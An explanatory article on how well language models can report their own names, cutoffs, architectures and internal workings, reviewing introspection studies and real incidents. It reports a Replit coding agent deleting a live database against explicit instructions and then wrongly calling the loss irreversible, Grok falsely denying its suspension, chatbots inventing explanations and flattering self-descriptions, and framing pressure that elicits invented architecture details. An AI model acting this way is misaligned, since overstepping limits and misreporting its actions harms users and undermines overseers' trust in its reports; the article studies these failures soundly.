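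The models then got free access to the web and coding tools so that they could test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came indirectly, when a model found out where its knowledge ended and assumed it must be some model released after that date. Variengien suspects that models' self-descriptions come more from what the training data says about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour. This explanation also fits the underestimates, since those earlier systems are weaker. He labels the results quick and experimental, and they cover two companies' models.

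Shankar saw a similar lag when he pressed models to identify themselves. Anthropic's models often gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more recent ones gave Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and other past names. He takes this as a sign that conversations from the companies' own chat apps later became training data, either because the companies used them directly or because users posted them on the web. The system prompts in those apps would have named the model then in use.

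### The date at which knowledge ends

Many developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, and outsiders can estimate one by asking the model about events with known dates. They can check the model's own answer about its cutoff against both.

The training cutoff a model states sometimes agrees with both its developer's documentation and test results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about the news and found that the same version's accuracy dropped for news after the end of October 2023. They also found two models whose stated cutoffs were far off.

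| Model | Date the model gave | Developer's date | Date estimated from a news quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

The training cutoff given by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was two years off even by the earlier of the two checks. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model to be very cautious about its knowledge, or that it is bad at assessing itself. Another possibility is that it picked up ChatGPT's cutoff from its training data, much as other models picked up ChatGPT's name. The original GPT-4 and early ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2021. ChatGPT constantly told users so, and many transcripts of those conversations are on the web.

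A small error in a self-reported cutoff means little, because "cutoff" can be defined in more than one way. *FinCutBench* (2026), which measures where models' financial knowledge ends, notes that Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for the end of its reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of its training data. The benchmark's own measurement was February. Either month would be a defensible answer, but one a year or two early would be wrong under both definitions.

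A model's apparent cutoff also depends on the subject of the questions. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff of its open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, and Pęzik and colleagues estimated October 2023 using questions about news. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the same model on economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Its accuracy fell to chance for data from after mid-2021, but it kept choosing answers marked "I know this value" for data up to early 2023.

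Qian and colleagues tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy and compared what the models got right with what they marked as known. One fact was the inflation rate for June 2023, with 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% as the possible answers. The model first picked a value. In a separate prompt, each value appeared twice, once labelled as known and once as a guess, so the model had to commit to both a value and a label. The researchers excluded from the accuracy score any number that a model could have got right by repeating the previous month's, which lowered the accuracy expected by chance to about 27%.

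GPT-5 answered 76% of these harder questions correctly but marked only 38% of all 2,226 facts as known. The questions covered a slightly different set of facts. More directly, GPT-5 was right about 61% of the facts it had marked as unknown. That share was 75% for facts from before its measured cutoff and 33% for later ones, which is not much better than chance.

The multiple-choice format may explain part of this gap. Recognising a number among four is easier than producing it, and a model that leans towards 3.0% without being sure could reasonably choose the option marked as a guess. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was wrong every time it said it didn't know, only that "I don't know" is a poor guide to what is in the weights.

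The researchers then told the model to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the fact in question. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction affected how the model described its knowledge without removing that knowledge.

Shankar got more encouraging results when he asked models for today's date with nothing in the context to help them. Their answers tracked his estimates of their cutoffs fairly well. Among models that seemed to share a cutoff, newer ones often gave later dates. Opus 4.7 gave an earlier date than Sonnet 5, which gave an earlier one than Fable 5 and Opus 5. He attributes this to post-training on more recent material. A model's answers about time can therefore be informative when someone compares many models and has an outside measurement to check them against. A user with one answer from one chatbot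 has neither, and can't tell whether the chatbot is more like Grok-4 or GPT-4o.

### Full designs on request

A closed model has had far less chance to learn its network's dimensions than its name, version or cutoff. Khadangi recorded how six closed models responded to increasingly detailed requests in sixty sessions, which produced the byte-level designs mentioned earlier.

Each session had three requests. In the first, the model was asked to imagine an audience ranging from children to machine-learning experts, in which a child asked what architecture it would prefer to have. It was also asked about the limits of its present design and urged to be completely open. In the second, the child became a mathematics champion, and the model was asked for details of the design. The third was a request for all of it as a diagram made of text characters. None of the requests contained any new information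 about how the model's developer had built it.

The designs had a lot in common, even across companies. Most had an internal workspace that the network kept updating before it wrote any words, and most let the network use more computation on harder problems. They usually also had some form of long-term memory, a way to send work to specialised modules, a step for checking results and a way to decide when to stop. Researchers had already published versions of nearly all these ideas.

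Many answers began with a sensible warning. GPT-6 Astra's reply stated that the model couldn't inspect its complete implementation, then described a network with a width of 1,024, a 128-slot workspace, six encoder blocks, four core blocks reused for up to 32 rounds, and six decoder blocks. Claude Opus 5's answer opened with doubts about whether the model had any introspective access, then proposed four layers, a repeating core of six, and four more layers, with an estimated 10.6 billion stored parameters.

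Grok 4.6 correctly distinguished public information about Grok 1, an early open-weight model, from the unpublished details of its successors. Its own proposed architecture, which it named HMR Net, had 48 blocks, a width of 4,096 and 64 expert modules, with four active at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer was less clear. It introduced its architecture as a wish for the future, but some of its later wording could be read as describing the present model.

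Khadangi calls this drift from justified uncertainty to unjustified detail an "epistemic jailbreak". In most of these answers the warning was true and nothing after it strictly contradicted it, since the model was designing something hypothetical. But readers can be misled if they remember the 128 slots and forget the warning, or if someone shares a screenshot of the diagram without the first paragraph.

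The most elaborate designs, with exact dimensions, pseudocode or estimates of computing cost, typically came from only one or two of the ten sessions with each model. People are most likely to share these answers as leaks. Someone who sees one online doesn't see the same model's plainer answers, and may take the unusual detail as a sign that the leak is genuine.

Khadangi also ran control sessions that kept the architectural request but removed the audience of children. The designs varied much more, and the shared outline no longer appeared reliably. If the models were recalling a stored specification, the framing might have changed whether they disclosed it, but it shouldn't have changed the designs this much. The control doesn't show which part of the framing mattered, because the first request also demanded openness and claimed that refusing would harm the children.

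GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI, produced designs with much the same core, a lasting internal state that the network refines repeatedly before it starts to write. Sol's design also shared most of its components with the one from Grok, which a different company developed. Details could have leaked to Astra through the synthetic data that GPT-5.6 generated for its training, but drawing on the same research papers would explain both resemblances.

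The study has clear limits as a test of self-knowledge. Its questions were largely about the design a model would prefer, not its present one. Khadangi judged by reading whether a theme was clearly or partly present, and another reader might have judged differently. The six models also ran under different hidden instructions. Most importantly, no one can score the dimensions without knowing the real architectures, so the sessions can't show how often statements about the present architecture are false.

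### The missing test

Researchers could measure that rate with open-weight models, whose dimensions are public. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the number of layers, width and vocabulary size of 39 such models from eight families. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what nine open-weight models can report about their own computation, also gives those models' context lengths. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, has 40 layers, a width of 5,120, a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a maximum context of 16,384 tokens. A researcher could ask each model for its own figures and check the answers against these lists, but no one seems to have published such a test.

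This test would be inexpensive. The researcher would load each model without a system prompt, tools or web access, and ask for each figure perhaps twenty times in fresh conversations. Half of the requests could be plain questions, and half could ask the model to write its own configuration file, which lists a network's dimensions. If the pressure to fill in a value matters as much as the argument about guessing implies, the configuration files should contain fewer admissions of ignorance and more wrong numbers than the answers to the plain questions.

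Some right answers would be lucky guesses. Many models with seven or eight billion parameters have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a model that always gave those numbers would score well on that part of the list. The researcher should report how a fixed guess performs, and how well the models do when given only the parameter count. It would also help to ask every model about all the others. If Qwen describes Phi-4 as accurately as Phi-4 does, then Phi-4 has no advantage in answering questions about itself.

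Changing the name a model is given would help show whether its answers come from public knowledge or from more direct access to its own structure. Suppose the system prompt tells Phi-4 that it is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the layer count it gives changes from 40 to 32, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The answer must then depend on the name, and the model is recalling what people have written about Llama. Fine-tuned models allow a similar check without a false prompt. Light fine-tuning can change a model's name and manner without changing its architecture, so a model with real access to its own structure should give the same layer count before and after.

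In a stricter version, researchers would remove a few layers from an open-weight model and retrain it briefly until it writes well again. The original training data would not describe the shortened network. If a 36-layer version of Phi-4 still gave its layer count as 40, it would be repeating text about the original. If it answered 36, and nothing in the retraining data revealed that number, researchers would have good reason to look for a mechanism.

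The results could also be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. If, to use invented figures, models with 32 layers answered "32" in 70% of attempts and models with other depths did so in 35%, the ratio would be 2. Anyone who got the answer "32" from an unfamiliar model would then know roughly how much weight to give it. At present, people can only argue about what the ratio is for a closed model's layer count.

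Applying results from open models to closed ones would take some care, because configuration files for open-weight models are on the web, along with tutorials and discussions that repeat their contents. A new model's training data can often include this material about its predecessors, which may have had the same dimensions. A closed model has no such public file to learn from, so a high score among open models could overstate how accurately closed ones report their dimensions. A low score would be easier to apply, because if models can't reliably state published dimensions, there is little reason to expect better from a model whose developer keeps them secret, unless the developer has trained it to give the answer.

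## Laboratory tests of whether models can report their own workings

A model that correctly states how many layers it has may only be repeating a web page, as any other model could. Researchers who study introspection therefore compare a model with an outsider, usually a second model given the same information. If the outsider does just as well, the first model's accuracy is not evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

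Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. By this standard, "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is probably not introspective even when GPT-4o writes it, because the name is likely to be in the model's fine-tuning data or its prompt.

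Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also requires a model's description to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. In his example, a model accurately calls itself "a transformer-based language model", but the statement lacks this causal link because the model says it only as a result of its developer's training. The link must also be internal to the network. A model that works out from its own strange replies that something is wrong doesn't meet this requirement, because another reader of the transcript could do the same.

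### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict small properties of answers they hadn't yet given. Typically, they described a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and asked for the second character of the answer the model would give. The model had to predict this without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then sent the prompt itself in a separate conversation and compared the answer with the prediction.

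At first, the models were bad at predicting their own behaviour. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 49.4% on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to see whether an outsider could predict it as well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, well below GPT-4o's own 49.4%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

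The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, it should have kept predicting that behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the network partly works out the answer it would give, then identifies the requested property from that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"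 Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o predicting Llama's behavior.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a different explanation for the advantage. GPT-4o may be a poor stand-in for Llama, because the two models come from different companies and were trained on different data. A fairer comparison would use a model almost identical to the one being tested.

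Their own experiment used 21 open-weight models, including copies of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature and measured each model's preference directly:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to paired sentences with its answer when asked which sentence was better English. Both methods matched human judgements well, but they often disagreed about particular pairs. Agreement between them was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no evidence that models had special access to their own workings.

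Even if a model's answers were based on its own probabilities, they would fit a near-identical model's probabilities almost as well, so the lack of a closer fit to its own doesn't settle the question by itself. The low agreement between the two methods within each model is stronger evidence against this, because they should have agreed more often if the answers were based on those probabilities.

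The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training. Whatever the reason, Llama predicted the second character of its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o did.

### Comparing an explanation with the calculation

A model can also predict its answer correctly and still misdescribe how it gets there. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude adds numbers and found that it didn't use the method taught in schools. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described that method anyway. Lindsey notes more generally that models can fail to describe the mechanisms they use to calculate.

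Most written explanations of addition describe the schoolbook method, so a model that had learned from them would give that explanation whatever its own network did. Without the tracing, a user would have had little reason to doubt the account, because the schoolbook method gives the same sum. Generated serving code can mislead in the same way if it runs.

### Planting a concept in the network

Researchers rarely know what state a network is in, so its reports about that state are hard to check. Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the word's concept. He added those numbers to the activity at one layer while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought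 and, if so, what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the right strength and in the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing the injected word and then named the concept correctly. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

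The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3%. By a rough estimate, a report like this is therefore more than six times as likely when a concept has been planted as when none has. A denial is much weaker evidence that nothing was planted, because even at the best settings the model failed to report most planted concepts. In one case it denied detecting any thought about the ocean and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

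The question also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, the model's answers suggested awareness of the planted concept in just 2 of 50 trials. Ordinary users ask without that explanation, and no researcher adjusts the strength of the state they are asking about.

Another of his experiments tested whether a model could tell if it had meant to write something. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as the model's own reply. When asked about it, Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. But when he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it said the word was intentional. The answer therefore depended on that earlier activity, which is good evidence that the model could access it. The result also shows that a planted internal state can produce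 a false report.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these and Llama 50.

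The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had planted. Almost 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. In a further test, the researchers put the planted word into the conversation as the model's first reply. This improved naming of the concept more than detection. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. When a model does name the concept, that may be because the injection makes it more likely to write the word.

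An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Latent Introspection* (2026) checks for this with 34 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias toward "yes", but the model gave more "yes" answers to some controls worded more like the real question. At one layer and injection strength, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. The researchers could defend the result only for layers where Qwen answered "yes" to the real question clearly more often than to the controls.

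There is decent evidence that models can sometimes detect a change in their own activity, but the signal carries little detail. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, researchers can verify only that the model detected a change and named the right concept. When a model adds that the thought feels "overly intense", that description may be made up.

### Games that need no self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models through their choices rather than their self-reports. He borrowed the idea from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can choose to skip a difficult test. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. A model with access to its own confidence should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

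Models can also judge difficulty from the question itself, as an outsider would, so Ackerman used statistics to remove the effect of visible clues such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its choice to answer never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation with the model's earlier uncertainty reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone.

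In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its previous answer to a question was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. It has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the first answer had been "lost in transmission". GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often when told the first answer was wrong. Random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain the increase on either of the two sets of questions he examined closely. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

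These results are harder to dismiss as imitation, because sounding self-aware did not help the models. But the information they used was about which answer they would give and their confidence in it.

### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

People more often ask models how they behave in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things like give in to pushback, lie under pressure or break a policy while using tools, then asked the models to predict those rates. The study covered nine sets of tests and models from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

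| How the researchers made the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Asked the model about itself, with a general description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Asked the model about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Asked about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Averaged other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | +0.35 |

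The model's own answer was no better a guide to its behaviour than a general one, and the average of other models' answers was a better guide. Each model's predictions also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). A separate model made better predictions from a record of past behaviour than the model that had produced the record.

Poor self-reports would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be no individual behaviour to know about. That was nearly true for the exam subjects the models found difficult, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But in some tests of tool use the share was as high as 97%, and the self-reports still did badly. When models were given the exact test questions, their self-predictions did add a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models (a partial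 correlation of 0.12). Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

The one reliable effect of putting "you" in the question was to make the answers more flattering. The rates of harmful behaviour in the models' general descriptions of themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than in their descriptions of AI agents. A model's statement that it wouldn't do something is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't.

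Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found a little more skill when they asked models narrower questions, such as whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their answer. They subtracted the score of a simple predictor based only on a model's usual behaviour, not on the specific example. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored +0.147, where 0 means no better than that predictor and the maximum is 1.

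In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a function that finds how deeply brackets are nested. When asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in functions, it gave a probability of 92%, saying that the usual solution calls one named "max". Only one of its five programs called any of them, and the other four kept track of the maximum by hand. Five programs are a small sample, but the prediction described what programmers usually write rather than what Opus 4.7 wrote. Someone who asks a model to guess the code it helped write for its developer could get the same kind of answer.

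Reports can also follow the wording of the context. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four frontier models an impossible task, in which the system rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the models had to rate, from 1 to 7, how unpleasant their current state was. They also had a tool that was described as clearing internal caches and returning them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message.

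After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, even though they were no closer to finishing the task. None of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. Szeider then kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, and the ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone could produce the whole effect.

He leaves open whether the models reported inaccurately or the description had changed some real internal state. In either case, the reports were poor indicators of progress on the task. They also show how a suggestion in the context can appear in a model's self-description, much as asking a model about a mixture-of-experts router tends to produce code for one.

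### Training models to explain themselves

Models may describe themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used tools that measure activity inside a network to produce correct explanations, then trained models on tens of thousands of these explanations.

In one task, the researchers replaced part of a network's internal activity as it completed "Paris is the capital of" with activity from the same sentence about Rome. The model had to predict whether this would change the output and, if so, to what. In another, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict the effect of removing the hint. All the questions were about Qwen3-8B.

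| Task | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing internal activity | 64.0% correct | 54.1% correct | 5.0% correct |
| Removing the hint | 83.4% correct | 58.1% correct | 8.9% correct |

Training made the largest difference, but Qwen also had a clear advantage over another model with the same training. This is among the best evidence that a model can learn to use information about itself that another model finds harder to get. Llama also needed less data than Qwen to learn a further task, describing what particular patterns of activity in Llama 3.1 8B represent. With only 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own final performance.

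That task also supports Song and colleagues' point about similarity. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own patterns, and Qwen scored 70.3 when describing those same patterns. But the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 on them, which was not significantly different from Llama 3.1 8B's score. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal activity, which a closely related model also has.

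When the question was about a piece of internal activity, the researchers fed that activity to the model as an extra input, which a chatbot user can't do. The trained models were also explaining the unmodified network, so strictly speaking each one was describing an earlier version of itself.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at narrow predictions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date. The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of behaviour. Zeng and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which improved self-prediction in three families of open-weight models and sometimes helped with types of question that weren't in the training. But they found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour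 better than Llama did, although self-prediction had an advantage on one task when Qwen was paired with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Training can therefore make self-descriptions more accurate without making them introspective.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should make agreement between a model's behaviour and its self-description an explicit goal of training. Developers could change either one to match the other. If a model says that it ignores irrelevant hints, for example, its developer could train it to ignore them. Such training could make chatbots' statements about their behaviour more reliable, but not their statements about servers, because training a model doesn't change the software that runs it.

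### How far the disagreement goes

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in the questions used. In the studies that find self-access, the questions are mostly about what is happening in the network during a single prompt, such as a planted concept or the first few letters of an answer. The clearest failures are on questions about the model's habits across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because information about a single answer can be present in the activity that produces it, but the rate at which a model gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations isn't present in any one of them. To report that rate, the model would have to have learned it as a fact, and ordinary training does little to teach it.

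On this view, both readings are right about different things. A chatbot's general account of itself is mostly a favourably biased description of AI assistants, but models also have some narrow access to their current activity, which training can improve. The failure on grammar doesn't fit this view well, because the probability a model assigns to a sentence is also a fact about a single input. A model evidently can't always report information that its network contains.

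Researchers also disagree about whether self-access improves as models become more capable. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, but the ranking of the others did not closely follow capability. Ackerman found that newer models generally did better in his games. Blandfort and Pawar detected no improvement in self-reports between small models and frontier ones, but their margin of error was wide enough to hide a small improvement. Opus 4.1 dates from August 2025, so its 20% success rate may understate what current models can do.

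In November 2026, researchers were still arguing over whether models can report their own workings. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a work reporting, according to its title, that language models recognise noise applied to their internal activity, and another called "Can LLMs introspect? A reality check".

### Layer counts, training data and serving code

In the positive results above, models predicted short answers, noticed planted concepts, acted on their confidence, and explained patterns of activity or the effects of changing an input. None of these results concerns a layer count, the contents of a training set or serving code. Li and colleagues asked about layers, but supplied the layer numbers themselves. Lindsey and the team that repeated his experiment planted concepts at many depths, but they asked the models what the thought was about, not where in the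 network it had appeared.

A model could in principle report its layer count, because the number of layers affects everything the network computes. But noticing an unusual pattern at one layer falls far short of counting all of them. The experiment proposed earlier, in which researchers remove some layers from an open-weight model and then ask for the new total, would meet Lindsey's requirement of a causal link.

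Models can sometimes describe how training data has affected their behaviour. Song and colleagues mention an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models could then state that their code was insecure. This is self-knowledge about an effect of training, but it doesn't reveal which documents a company used, how many there were or where they came from.

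A few details of deployment also affect the network's calculations. One is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) examines whether models are aware of being quantised. A model that could detect quantisation could report something useful about how its operator runs it, but only because quantisation changes those calculations.

Sampling temperature controls how readily the serving code picks less likely tokens. It is applied outside the network, but it affects the text, which goes back into the model's context. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test for claims that a model knows its own temperature. The model writes a sentence and estimates the temperature, and then other models estimate it from the same prompt and sentence. Very odd wording suggests a high temperature to any reader,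 but the model that wrote the sentence might do better if it could tell that it had considered the tokens in its context unlikely.

Most of the serving code doesn't leave even that much of a trace. Suppose a company's servers delete cached work after either 300 or 600 seconds, and the model receives exactly the same context in both cases. Its weights are also the same, so apart from tiny numerical differences, the network does the same calculation and gives each possible answer the same probability:

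P(answer | 300 seconds) = P(answer | 600 seconds)

The likelihood ratio is 1 no matter how good the model is at introspection. The same is true for a hidden router's rules or a filter's threshold whenever changing them doesn't change the model's context or weights.

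## Incidents in which a chatbot's account of itself could be checked

Unlike a researcher running a laboratory test, a user of a commercial chatbot usually doesn't know the right answer in advance and can't inspect the company's systems. Occasionally the facts become known because the user tries something the chatbot called impossible, an employee publicly corrects the chatbot, or the company confirms a document the chatbot recited. In these cases the same product often produces both true and false statements, sometimes in the same conversation.

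### The database that Replit could restore

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After more than a week of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the deleted data included 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

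Lemkin asked whether a rollback could undo the damage. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent replied that the deletion was irreversible because its command had replaced the existing tables with empty ones. The agent also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. Replit then required the agent to search the company's documentation.

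The agent's reasoning would have been sound for a database with no backup. But the deletion command wouldn't have revealed whether Replit's platform kept copies elsewhere, and the model seems to have assumed what is often true of databases. It would probably have given the same answer if there had been no backup, so Lemkin could learn almost nothing from the answer about whether one existed.

Other parts of the agent's account were right, although nothing in their tone set them apart. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent named the command it had run and the instruction it had broken, which was in a project file called replit.md. Masad later confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The model had access to the command and the instruction, in its context or in a file it could open, but not to the backup policy.

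The agent also gave a motive, writing that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. Nobody can check this, and a human engineer might say the same after such an accident. Heise adds that Lemkin was by then apparently using Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4. If he switched after the deletion, the model that gave this explanation was not the one that did the deleting.

Published accounts repeated the false claim about backups even after the recovery. Analytics India Magazine reported that the operation could not be reversed, then mentioned Replit's one-click restore in the same article. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback features. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". A later model could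 learn the false claim from these pages, and a user who searched the web to check that model's answer could find the same pages and think they confirmed it.

### Explanations without a known cause

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) describes the conflicting explanations Grok gave when users asked why. According to one, X had suspended the account after Grok accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. According to another, quoted by NDTV, the suspension had never happened and a screenshot of it was fake.

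The denial was false, but the reason for the suspension is harder to establish. X gave no official explanation at the time. Musk called it "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to PC Gamer. Rolling Stone reported, according to The London Economic, that Grok's last reply before the suspension was about a pornographic video, not geopolitics. The Gaza explanation could still be right, but X's moderation system made the decision outside the model, so someone would have had to give Grok the reason.

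One of Grok's more careful answers could make an earlier guess look like evidence. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok said the reason for its suspension was unclear and correctly noted that neither X nor xAI had issued a statement. Grok then cited "now-deleted posts" in which it had attributed the suspension to comments about Gaza. Grok can search posts on X, so it had probably found its own earlier answers or other people's reports of them. A reader might have mistaken this repetition of Grok's own explanation for a second source.

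The blog AI Weirdness asked ChatGPT to explain events that had never happened. In a conversation with no history, the blogger complained that ChatGPT had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and said it had given too much weight to charisma and "a commanding physical presence". It also apologised for advising the blogger to trade a cow for three beans.

ChatGPT may have recognised these as jokes and played along, so the blogger also tried an ordinary complaint, that it had advised planting radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had never given that advice either, but it explained the mistake by saying it had used timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. The blogger didn't count how often ChatGPT objected to a false premise, and newer models may object more often. Still, if a chatbot will readily explain a decision it never made, its explanation of a real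 decision is poor evidence of the cause.

A company that controls a chatbot can test what causes its behaviour, which is better than relying on what the chatbot writes about its own motives. After Grok posted offensive replies in July 2025, xAI changed parts of Grok's instructions and observed the effects. In a statement quoted in Willison (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to three passages, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human".

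### The wrong model and the imaginary laptop

In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk posted a video of a conversation with ChatGPT Voice about the number of e's in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered three, spelled out the word with all four e's, and still insisted there were three. It had also called its underlying model, GPT-6, "pretty much" the smartest model available.

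An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that ChatGPT Voice was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1. It could delegate a question to a more powerful model, but it hadn't done so in the video. When Husk asked why a user's objections didn't trigger delegation, the employee called this a "good point".

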